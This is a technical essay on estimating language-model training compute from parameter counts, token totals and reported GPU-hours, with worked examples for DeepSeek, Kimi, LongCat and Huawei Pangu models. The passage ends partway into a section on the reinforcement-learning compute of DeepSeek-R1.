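| Real experts per layer | Active parameters | 6ND estimate for 20 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.6 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8 (average) | 27 billion | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 12 | 31.3 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

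The correct N is the average number of active parameters per token, because training compute is the sum of the compute spent on each token, and that sum over 20 trillion tokens equals the average times 20 trillion. The top and bottom of the range describe individual tokens, so they aren't error bars for the whole run.

Without a constraint, the model tended to use the zero-computation experts too little, so Meituan kept adjusting the scores of the real experts during training to make tokens use eight of them on average. The average settled after about 20 billion tokens, a thousandth of the run, and then stayed within 1 percent of its target. A 1 percent change in the number of real experts changes N by only 0.3 percent, because N also includes attention and other fixed parts. The number of real experts used per token still varied widely, with a standard deviation of about three.

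If Meituan had published only the range, an estimator might have used the midpoint, 25 billion, which is 8 percent too low. A better option, for anyone with enough hardware, is to run the released weights on sample text and count how many real experts the router picks, although the result depends somewhat on the text.

Meituan also trained LongCat-Flash as a 14-layer model for the first tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make the final 28-layer model. Each of those early tokens took about half as much compute, but they were such a small part of the run that counting them at full depth changes the total by well under 1 percent.

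### Experts that work at a different width

Using the wrong dimension from a model's configuration can make the expert parameter count wrong by a factor of two. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists a hidden size of 7,168 for attention in Moonshot's model and a width of 3,072 for each expert, the same as in V4-Pro. The model has 896 routed experts in each of 92 layers. Calculating their size as for V4-Pro would give 5.4 trillion parameters, nearly double the model's stated total of 2.8 trillion.

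The page also lists a "latent" dimension of 3,584. If the experts work on compressed vectors of that length, each has 33 million parameters and together they hold 2.72 trillion, which fits the model's total. Checking the total first helps because experts account for most of it, so a mistake about their shape is easy to spot. The same mistake could go unnoticed in the active count, because attention makes up a larger share of it and is harder to calculate.

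Vision encoders are small compared with the rest of the model. Kimi K3's encoder has 401 million parameters, while the whole model has 104 billion active parameters. V4.1-Flash's encoder probably has between 400 and 500 million, judging by its 32 layers and width of 1,024.

The encoder's size alone slightly understates its compute in V4.1-Flash, because it processes nine small patches of an image for every image token that the language model receives. Still, if all the multimodal tokens were image tokens, the encoder would add only about 2 percent to the 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek had also trained the encoder separately beforehand, first on about 47 billion image-text pairs. The encoder would need less than 1 percent of the language model's compute for one pass over those images at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such training, and more if the images were larger.

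### The error that remains

The recounts are very close to the stated figures for the four models whose dimensions the developers describe in detail. The table gives parameters in billions and uses the average for LongCat-Flash.

| Model | Total, stated | Total, recounted | Active, stated | Active, recounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 | 284.3 | 13 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | 1,573 | 49 | 48.9 |
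| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without Engram tables | 552 | 551.9 | 16 | 16.1 |
| LongCat-Flash | 560 | 560.7 | 27 | 27.1 |

The stated and recounted active parameter counts differ most for V4-Flash, by 2 percent, and rounding explains the difference. A stated "13 billion" could mean anything from 12.5 to 13.5 billion, an uncertainty of 4 percent either way, and the recount removes most of that uncertainty.

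DeepSeek evidently leaves the input embedding table out of its active parameter counts, as a FLOP estimate should. Including the table would bring the three DeepSeek models to 13.8, 49.8 and 16.8 billion, which round to 14, 50 and 17, but the published figures are 13, 49 and 16.

When the weights are public and the right parameters are counted, N is uncertain by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. For V4-Pro, using the recounted 48.9 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion lowers the estimate from 9.70 × 10^24 to about 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Attention during long-sequence training makes a bigger difference, as would even a modest error in the figure of 33 trillion tokens.

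## What a stated token total covers

An analyst can count a model's parameters (N) from the released weights but has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens (D). Developers don't all include the same things in D, and misreading what it covers can change a compute estimate by anything from a few percent to a factor of two or more.

### Tokens processed

D is the number of tokens the model processed in pre-training, which can differ from the number in the dataset. If the model trained on a document twice, its tokens count twice, because the second pass takes as much computation as the first.

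A dataset's token count can be larger than D. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mathematics model from the company Paradigma. Its developers assembled 346 billion tokens but used only 236 billion in the final pre-training run. Using the dataset's size as D would overstate the compute by 47 percent. The lower number is consistent with the paper's other figures, since about 449,000 training steps of 524,000 tokens each come to 235 billion.

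A dataset can also be smaller than D, if the developer repeats parts of it. *Kimi K2* describes a test in which Moonshot trained an early version of the model on the same reference text in three ways: ten passes over the original, ten passes over one rewritten version, and a single pass over ten different rewritten versions. If the rewritten versions are about as long as the original, D is the same in all three cases, though the last has ten times as many distinct tokens as the first. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 24, 27 and 29 percent respectively. (The compute that Moonshot used to write the new versions isn't part of D.)

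D also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer of Motif 3, a Korean model, can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a total of 12.5 trillion tokens and says the same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares. The right D for Motif 3's training compute is 12.5 trillion, because the model was trained on those tokens. But D is a poor way to compare how much text models were trained on, because 12.5 trillion Motif tokens contain at least 20 percent more text than 12.5 trillion tokens from any of those other tokenizers.

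### Stages inside and outside the total

Developers usually train on short sequences first and on long ones near the end. DeepSeek has counted the long-sequence stage in some stated totals but not in others. V3's 14.8 trillion tokens exclude the 126 billion used to lengthen its context window, while V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion include the 11 trillion processed in million-token sequences.

For Kimi K2 the answer isn't stated outright. Moonshot says that it processed 15.5 trillion tokens, made up of 10 trillion at a constant learning rate (the size of the parameter adjustments) and 5.5 trillion at a falling one. It then describes 400 billion tokens of "annealing", at a still lower rate, and 60 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, both "towards the end of pre-training". These 460 billion tokens probably come on top of the 15.5 trillion. The two main stages already add up to 15.5 trillion, and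 the annealing phase starts at exactly the learning rate where the second of them finished. Moonshot's more precise figure for K2's active parameters is 32.6 billion, which gives:

- 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.03 × 10^24 FLOP
- 6 × 32.6 billion × 15.96 trillion = 3.12 × 10^24 FLOP

The ambiguity is therefore worth only 3 percent.

K2's successor, K2.5, has a longer final stage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists 15 trillion tokens of joint training on text and images, all in sequences of about 4,000 tokens, followed by 500 billion and then 200 billion tokens as the sequence length grew from 32,768 to 262,144. These last 700 billion tokens add less than 5 percent to the token count but could add a good deal more to the compute. If K2.5's attention heads have the same dimensions as V3's, and the 500 billion tokens were all at the shorter length and the 200 billion at the longer, this stage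 took up to 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the 6ND figure for it. The true number is lower if Moonshot blocked attention between separate documents.

V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens and K2.5's 15 trillion include both text and images, and an image token takes as much computation in the language model as a text token. D counts the tokens that reach the language model. K2.5's vision encoder averages groups of up to four consecutive video frames before passing them on, so counting what the encoder processed would overstate D.

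The total usually excludes the encoder's separate training. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash's encoder on 47 billion image-text pairs, then attached it to a language model and trained it on another 236 billion tokens. It kept the encoder but discarded that language model, so the 45 trillion tokens include neither stage. The pairs can't be added to D without a figure for the number of tokens in each. The 236 billion tokens can be added, but they would make little difference. Even if the discarded model had 16 billion active parameters, as many as V4.1-Flash, the second stage would have taken about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 percent of the main run.

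Moonshot prepared K2.5's encoder in a similar way, on about 1 trillion tokens. It attached the encoder to Moonlight, a smaller language model with 3 billion active parameters, and trained only the encoder. Each of Moonlight's fixed active parameters still took 4 FLOP per token, 2 in the forward pass and 2 to carry the error back to the encoder. With the encoder's own compute included, the stage took roughly 1 to 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Adding the extra trillion tokens to D would instead count 6 FLOP per token for each of K2.5's 32.6 billion active parameters, giving about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is at least ten times too much.

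It is easy to make this kind of mistake with the K2.5 report. It says in one sentence that pre-training processed about 15 trillion tokens across three stages, but its table lists 1 trillion, 15 trillion and 0.7 trillion tokens for those stages. The table is more reliable, because the text later repeats that the joint stage alone covered 15 trillion.

### Releases that continue an earlier run

K2.5 did not start from random parameters. Moonshot took a version of K2 saved near the end of its pre-training and trained it on an "additional" 15 trillion tokens. The headline figure therefore describes only the second half of K2.5's pre-training:

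- Inherited from K2: 15.5 trillion tokens, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Joint training on text and images: 15 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Long sequences: 0.7 trillion tokens, 0.1 × 10^24 FLOP by 6ND
- Total: 31.2 trillion tokens, 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Using 15 trillion as D would give less than half the correct training compute. The total is slightly uncertain because "near the end" could mean that K2.5 inherited a little less than 15.5 trillion tokens, but each trillion fewer lowers the estimate by only 3 percent.

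An estimator can also overcount compute by adding the totals for two models when one includes the other. K2.5's pre-training total of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP already includes the 3.0 × 10^24 that Moonshot used for K2, so the two models together took about 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the two figures gives 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which counts K2's run twice.

DeepSeek continued training its V3 family twice, both times on a much smaller scale than the original run. The model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, describes a longer version of V3's context extension, with 630 billion tokens at a context length of 32,000 tokens and 209 billion at 128,000. DeepSeek then built V3.2, which uses sparse attention, from a V3.1 base model. According to the V3.2 report, this took 2.1 billion tokens to train the new attention indexer alone and 943.7 billion to train the whole model with it.

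| Model | Tokens added | Tokens in total | 6ND estimate for the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.9 trillion, with context extension | 14.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.84 trillion | 15.6 to 15.8 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.95 trillion | 16.6 to 16.7 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

The totals for the later models are ranges because it is unclear from V3.1's card whether the new context extension followed V3's original one or replaced it. Either way, the two continuations add about 12 percent to the 6ND estimate. The correction for attention is again larger than usual. Assuming V3's attention and no blocking between documents, V3.1's 0.84 trillion long-sequence tokens would take about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with the 6ND estimate of 1.9 × 10^23.

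The V3.2 report alone lists less than a trillion training tokens, about one-seventeenth of the real total. Adding up the last column of the table gives 10.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the family, but DeepSeek used only about 3.7 × 10^24.

### When the developer gives no total

D is hard to find for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The model card on Hugging Face lists 104 billion active parameters (N) but no token total, and the abstract of the technical report doesn't give one either. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* and the newsletter genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* both summarize the full report at length without mentioning a total.

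Most of K2.5's total came from K2, but Moonshot almost certainly trained K3 from scratch, because K3 has 93 layers where K2 has 61, and a different attention design. Whatever the value of D, each trillion tokens adds 6 × 104 billion × 1 trillion = 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the run passes 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens.

| Assumed D | Where the assumption comes from | 6ND estimate for Kimi K3 |
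| --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 trillion | Kimi K2's total | 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 33 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 45 trillion | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's total | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 49 trillion | Kimi K2's ratio of tokens to active parameters | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

K3 probably passed 10^25. It would have stayed below that only if Moonshot had trained it on about as many tokens as K2, even though K3 has three times K2's active parameters and DeepSeek was by then using two or three times as many tokens. Attention would also raise the total a little. How far past 10^25 the run went is much less certain. The last row is especially weak evidence because Moonshot chose a new ratio of tokens to parameters for K3, as Neurohive reports. Even a stated token total would need checking, because it might not include the final "cooldown", in which Moonshot trained on sequences of up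 to 1 million tokens, compared with up to 64,000 in the main run.

Another option is to borrow the total from an earlier model in the same family. In a chart of mathematics scores against training compute, Prignano and colleagues assumed that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models were trained on the same number of tokens that Alibaba had reported for Qwen3, 36 trillion. They marked these points as assumptions, drew dashed arrows toward the larger budgets that Alibaba's claims about the family imply, and warned that the arrows aren't verified bounds.

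Such an assumption is good enough for some comparisons but not others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained on 36 trillion tokens would have taken 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 500 times the 1.7 × 10^21 that Prignano and colleagues estimate for their own model, Limite. If the true token count were double or half that, the gap would still be at least 250-fold, and their point that Limite needed far less compute would stand. The same assumption would be useless for deciding whether a model lies just above or just below a legal threshold. It also becomes less reliable if the new generation has a different tokenizer.

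Other points on the same chart leave out part of the model's training history. The point for MiniCPM5 2B includes only 1 trillion tokens of mid-training, with an arrow marking the omitted earlier pre-training. The point for VibeThinker 3B covers a single stage. Prignano and colleagues say so in an appendix, but anyone who copied just the numbers into a table would lose those qualifications.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

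Epoch AI's last resort, inferring compute from benchmark scores, works in outline like this:

1. Collect models whose training compute is known and that have scores on the same benchmark.
2. Plot the scores against the logarithm of compute and fit a curve.
3. Find where the new model's score falls on the curve and read off the compute.
4. Repeat this with other benchmarks, and use the scatter of the known models around each curve to set the margin of error.

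This works only if the new model turns compute into scores about as efficiently as the models that the curve came from. Developers are constantly trying to break that relationship. Moonshot reports that K3 has roughly 2.5 times K2's overall scaling efficiency, which means that it reaches the same error on held-out text with about 2.5 times fewer FLOP. If K3 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a curve fitted to models as efficient as K2 would suggest 5 × 10^25. (Benchmark scores may not improve by the same factor as the error on held-out text, so the size of the mistake is itself hard to predict.)

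Better data can also inflate compute estimates based on benchmark scores. In Moonshot's rewriting test, accuracy on SimpleQA rose by five percentage points with no change in the number of tokens processed. Someone estimating compute from a compute-score curve would mistake that gain for extra training.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can cause far larger errors because much of the resulting skill comes from computation that went into the other model. For example, with an ordinary prompt and up to 8,192 tokens per answer, Limite's base model solved 3 percent of the problems in the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. After distillation from millions of filtered solutions, and with much longer answers allowed, it solved 82 percent. Yet by the 6ND formula, pre-training accounts for nearly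 nine-tenths of the compute that Prignano and colleagues count. Their count includes distillation and fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

The finished Limite scored 89 percent on the 2025 edition of the exam, compared with 96 percent for Kimi K2.5. By the estimates above, K2.5's pre-training took about 3,500 times the compute implied by Limite's token count. An analyst who inferred Limite's compute from its exam score could therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

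Limite is an extreme case, since Paradigma trained it almost entirely on mathematics. When asked to explain photosynthesis, it started describing cell division. Combining benchmarks from unrelated subjects would identify a specialized model like Limite, so the method should work better on general-purpose models. But combining benchmarks doesn't correct for improvements that raise scores in every subject, such as a better architecture or cleaner data. A curve fitted to older models will therefore tend to overstate a newer model's compute, and analysts would need to know the developer's efficiency gain to correct for it.

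### How often developers disclose it

Most developers of open-weight models state how much data they used. Islam and Zaman (*What Carries Forward?*, 2026) audited 41 releases from 17 model families, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. They gave each release one point or none on each of 24 pre-training items from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. ChatGPT searched the technical reports and related official documents for evidence and proposed scores. Both researchers then checked every decision, one after the other, so the second reviewed existing scores rather than scoring independently.

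Of the 27 releases classed as open-weight, 23 earned the point for data size, as did all 14 releases with more fully open data and code. Only two of the 41 met the criterion for compute used in the final training run, and neither was in the open-weight group.

The compute criterion requires a figure and an explanation of how the developer measured or estimated it. Meta had published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training Llama 3.1 but got no point because it didn't explain its method. Usable compute figures are therefore somewhat more common than two in 41. The data-size criterion requires precision to only one significant figure, and developers don't have to say whether the number counts repeated passes, so a developer can earn the point and still leave D ambiguous.

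DeepSeek's score fell over time. DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V2 and the company's first language model each got 6 out of 24, V3 got 5, V3.2 got 4 and V4-Flash got 3. The average for open-weight releases was 5.2. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in its family and found that scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

Part of such a drop can come from how they treat inherited information. They credited an earlier report only if the later release explicitly said that the details still applied, so a developer that kept its old procedure without saying so would lose the point. They defend this rule by arguing that a shared family name doesn't show that the data or training arrangements stayed the same, and they recommend that each release list which earlier descriptions still hold. With such a list for models like V3.2 and K2.5, estimators would also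 know exactly which tokens to add. DeepSeek's falling score has so far had little effect on 6ND estimates, since its V4 report still gives both parameter counts and token totals.

### Why the weights can't confirm it

The released weights contain no record of the number of training tokens. Each training step adjusts the same numbers and overwrites their previous values, so a model with 49 billion active parameters has the same size and shape after 1 trillion tokens as after 33 trillion.

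More training usually makes a model better at predicting text, so an outsider could measure the model's error and estimate how many tokens it took to reach it. But cleaner data or a better optimizer could produce the same error with fewer tokens, which is also a problem when inferring compute from benchmarks. To separate these causes, the outsider would need to train similar models on similar data, and developers rarely release enough information to do so. None of the 27 open-weight releases in the audit came with training code or with a description of the data complete enough to rebuild it. None of the 41 releases named an independent party with direct access to the training data.

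Outsiders can check whether a developer's figures agree with one another. *Kimi K2* gives a batch size of 67 million tokens, so 15.5 trillion tokens should take about 231,000 steps. The report's chart of the whole run has an axis labeled up to 200,000 steps, which fits. This kind of check can reveal a typing error or a misunderstanding about which stages the total includes, but not a total that has been misstated consistently, because the batch size, chart and token count all come from the developer.

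The estimate is also proportional to D, so if the true total were 20 percent higher than the stated one, the 6ND figure would be 20 percent higher too. The weights alone would not show which total was correct. Training logs, or intermediate versions of the model saved at known points in the run, would help somewhat in checking it. Developers more often disclose the number of GPU-hours, which limits how many operations the chips could have performed.

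## Checking an estimate against reported GPU-hours

A chip can't perform more operations in an hour than its peak speed allows, so a developer that publishes its GPU-hours also puts a ceiling on its training compute. Multiplying the ceiling by the run's utilization gives an estimate that doesn't use parameters or tokens at all:

Training compute = chips × hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

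Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. One version of it, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At 16-bit precision, a V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second, and Epoch assumed a utilization of 30 percent:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Epoch had to guess two of these inputs. It inferred the precision, which the developer didn't state, from the date and the size of the company, and it assumed the utilization. At 50 percent utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. For another model, MedBERT, Epoch says missing details about precision and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four. A 6ND estimate needs none of these guesses, so Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

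When a developer publishes a model's parameter count, training tokens and GPU-hours, an analyst can check the 6ND estimate by calculating the utilization it implies. This is the estimate divided by the most compute the chips could have performed in the reported GPU-hours. Utilization can't exceed 100 percent, and a result well above the usual 30 to 50 percent suggests that one of the numbers is wrong or that the analyst misinterpreted it.

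### DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours

DeepSeek-V3 is the best test case because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives all three. Pre-training took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million GPU-hours. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with export rules. Denain and Wu put the H800's 16-bit peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same as the H100's.

- Most the chips could have done: 2.664 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP
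- Implied utilization: 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.5 × 10^24 = 35 percent

The result depends on which operations the analyst counts and which peak they divide by. The 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit one.

| Operations counted | Total for 14.8 trillion tokens | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6ND only | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| Parameters and attention | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 39.0% | 19.5% |
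| The same, with the masked half of attention | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 43.7% | 21.8% |

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported that V3's utilization, measured against the 16-bit peak, was 38.94 percent excluding the masked half of attention and 43.73 percent including it. The table's figures are within a tenth of a percentage point of these.

V3's training mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so neither peak is quite the right comparison. The precision-weighted total of about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP is 23 percent of the 16-bit peak, so at top speed the chips could have finished the arithmetic in about a quarter of the time they took.

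Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* also arrived at 23 percent, but using a different calculation. It divided the 6ND estimate by an 8-bit peak of 1.5 quadrillion FLOP per second, assuming that DeepSeek had the PCIe version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues later said that the chips were the faster SXM version, which lowers Epoch's figure to 17 percent. Even with the model, tokens and hours known, assuming the wrong version of the chip changed the answer by almost a third.

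Much of the lost time went on moving data. V3's experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to eight experts and back in 58 of the model's layers. Epoch calculated that the outward trips in the forward pass alone would take more than 11 days if nothing else happened meanwhile. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. However, up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handled communication instead of training arithmetic. The chips also spent about 2 of the 20 seconds in each training step waiting for work from other chips.

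### How much the agreement proves

The match between 39.0 and 38.94 percent shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, but it doesn't show that they are true. DeepSeek's published speed per chip follows from its own operation count and token rate, and its utilization is that speed divided by the peak. An outsider who starts from the tokens and the hours is repeating DeepSeek's calculation, so the two answers would agree even if DeepSeek had invented the inputs.

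The details are at least consistent across two documents published five months apart. Zhao and colleagues report 19.926 seconds per training step and 272.8 billion tokens per day, which works out to 62.9 million tokens per step. That equals 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the batch size that the technical report gives for most of the run.

The check does rule out large overestimates. Using V3's 671 billion total parameters for N would imply a utilization of about 630 percent, which is impossible. The check also limits how many tokens DeepSeek could have left out of its reported count. At 50 percent utilization, the reported hours would have been enough for about 19 trillion tokens, so the true total could not be 30 trillion unless the reported hours are also wrong.

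This check is much worse at detecting unreported hours, which DeepSeek's critics suspected. If the run had used twice the reported hours, utilization would have been 19.5 percent, which is low but not unheard of. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports average utilization of 18 percent for a recent run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Extra hours would raise the cost of V3 but would not change the 6ND estimate of its compute.

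Other companies' runs provide better evidence. The programmer Simon Willison, in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, compared V3's hours with the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Llama needed 11 times as many operations as V3 because it is a dense model and uses all 405 billion parameters on every token, compared with V3's 37 billion. That accounts for Meta using 11 times as many hours, a gap that many people found suspicious. 6ND implies a utilization of 33 percent for Llama, close to V3's 35 percent. If anything, V3's hours look high, since 8-bit arithmetic should have let DeepSeek do more operations per hour than Meta. Epoch made a similar point about the modest utilization and found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its costs.

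*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict a similar total, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Together these figures imply a speed of about 320 trillion FLOP per second per chip, which is ordinary for an H100 or H800. The prediction is only weak confirmation, because it shows that the reported hours are normal for a model of this kind, not that DeepSeek recorded them correctly.

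### Hours worked and hours reserved

DeepSeek says that pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million GPU-hours, so the total appears to be calculated from the rate rather than logged from the time DeepSeek had the cluster reserved. The daily rate that Zhao and colleagues give implies 2.667 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the reported total, so that total includes no time lost to broken chips or restarts.

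DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll the training back, but hardware failures could still have interrupted it. Zhao and colleagues describe crashed servers and failed chips as a common cause of restarts in long runs. If DeepSeek lost any time to such failures, that time probably isn't in the total.

Other developers count GPU-hours differently. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 258,048 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of MiniMax-M1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That equals 512 chips running 24 hours a day for exactly 21 days, so the figure appears to be calendar time multiplied by the number of chips.

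A compute estimate based on GPU-hours has to use a utilization figure that covers the same part of the run as the hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 percent utilization for steady training, but the average over all steps was 18 percent because the system ran slowly after each restart. Applying the 21 percent figure to the whole run would overstate its compute by about a sixth.

### The $5.576 million figure

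DeepSeek turned V3's GPU-hours into dollars by assuming a rental price of $2 per hour:

- Pre-training: 2.664 million hours, $5.328 million
- Context extension: 119,000 hours, $238,000
- Post-training: 5,000 hours, $10,000
- Total: 2.788 million hours, $5.576 million

The price per GPU-hour is an assumption, so the dollar figure is less certain than the hours. Denain and Wu use $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for Chinese companies, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicted 2.5 million hours but a cost of only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumed cheaper chips.

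The $5.576 million figure estimates the cost of renting the chips used for V3 at $2 per chip-hour, not what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. The technical report calls the 2,048 chips "our cluster", so DeepSeek may never have paid rent for them. Renting that many chips for a full year at the same rate would cost about $36 million, and V3 needed them for just under two months. The figure also leaves out salaries and earlier research. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* puts DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

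### Models trained on Huawei chips

Few other Chinese developers publish enough to repeat the V3 check. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2,016 H800 chips but gives no training hours or token count. Huawei has published more about its Pangu models, which it trains on its own Ascend chips, but its figures are harder to interpret.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a model with 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters. About 6,000 Ascend chips processed 1.46 million tokens per second, at a stated utilization of 30.0 percent. The speed per chip follows from the rule of 6:

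- All chips: 6 × 39 billion × 1.46 million = 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- Each chip: 3.4 × 10^17 ÷ 6,000 = 57 trillion FLOP per second

If 57 trillion is 30 percent of the peak, the peak is about 190 trillion. Huawei's figures for an earlier setup, with 4,000 chips at 18.9 percent, imply the same peak, so Huawei evidently calculated both percentages the same way.

But 190 trillion seems too low for these chips. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training software for a newer Ascend system, uses a peak of about 353 trillion per chip, derived from the ratio of speed to utilization in training logs. With that peak, Pangu Ultra MoE's utilization would be 16 percent, about half of what Huawei states.

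Most likely, Huawei counted more than 6N FLOP per token, and its chips' peak was somewhat below 353 trillion FLOP per second. Adding attention and the extra prediction module would raise the count from 234 billion FLOP per token to between 305 and 370 billion, depending on whether Huawei included the masked half of attention. This assumes that the model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, as in the paper's small preliminary experiment, and has attention heads like V3's. At 30 percent utilization, the chips' peak would then be roughly 250 to 300 trillion FLOP per second.

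With Nvidia chips, the peak is usually the most reliable input to a hardware estimate, but here an outsider who combined 6,000 chips, a peak of 353 trillion operations per second and the stated 30 percent utilization would get nearly twice the compute that 6N implies. The software is another source of doubt, because Huawei trained the model with MindSpeed, and *ForgeTrain* (2026), which compares training software on Nvidia and Ascend chips, could not establish whether MindSpeed's logged speeds are based on a count of every operation or a coarser approximation.

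Utilization on Ascend chips was changing fast. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that Huawei raised utilization on a cluster of about 10,000 chips from 30 to 41 percent within a month. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), which covers a smaller Huawei model, reports a 35 percent relative improvement in utilization. A single utilization figure may therefore apply to only part of a long training run.

Even the amount of data is unclear, because Huanqiu says only that Pangu Ultra MoE trained stably on more than "18TB" of data. If that means 18 trillion tokens, the 6ND estimate is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but if it means 18 terabytes of text, at around four bytes per token, the estimate is only about a quarter of that. The first reading is more likely, since the second would mean that Huawei's model trained on less than a third as many tokens as V3. At the speed reported in the paper, 18 trillion tokens would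 have taken 143 days and about 21 million chip-hours, nearly eight times V3's pre-training hours for 28 percent more operations. Because this total is projected from the speed rather than reported, it can't be used to test the estimate.

Huawei's older PanGu-Σ does have a published run length. Wikiwand's *Huawei PanGu*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, reports that it trained on 329 billion tokens for over 100 days on 512 Ascend 910 chips. The article lists 1.085 trillion total parameters but no active count. Using the total for N would give 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and finishing that in 100 days would require about 480 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, well above even the newer system's peak of 353 trillion. The model must therefore have used only a small part of its parameters on each token, but calculating that share from the hours would require a reliable utilization figure.

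Huawei's more recent openPangu-2.0-Pro has 18 billion active parameters and was trained on about 34 trillion tokens, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). The 6ND formula gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little more than V3. The article gives no chip count or run length to check this estimate against.

### DeepSeek-V4 without the hours

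Neither the introduction to *DeepSeek-V4* nor the model card gives a GPU-hour total like the one reported for V3, so an analyst can only predict the total.

Training V4-Pro with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 7.8 million H800-hours at V3's 35 percent utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training by Chinese companies, partly because of the H800's slower connections. At 15 percent, the run would take about 18 million H800-hours. DeepSeek has tested some of V4's software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, though for running models rather than training them. If it had trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips at Pangu Ultra MoE's speed, the run would have taken about 47 million chip-hours.

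## Reinforcement learning and the $294,000 reported for DeepSeek-R1

A 6ND estimate leaves out reinforcement learning because D counts only pre-training tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, and the compute per token differs from that of pre-training. Adding those tokens to D would therefore give the wrong total, even if the developer published their number. DeepSeek has released enough detail about R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, to show how much compute this stage took in early 2025. Developers have published much less about the larger efforts since then.

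### Counting the operations

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Each training step worked like this:

1. The software took 32 questions, such as mathematics problems with known solutions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, for a total of 512.
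2. A program graded the answers, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one or by running the model's code against tests.
3. A "reference" copy of the model calculated how likely it would have been to write each token. Training penalized large departures from this copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.
4. The software compared each answer's grade with the others for the same question and adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

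The comparison in step 4 subtracts the group's average grade from each answer's grade and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a grade of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 earn the same grade, the model learns nothing from the comparison, but the chips have done just as much computation.

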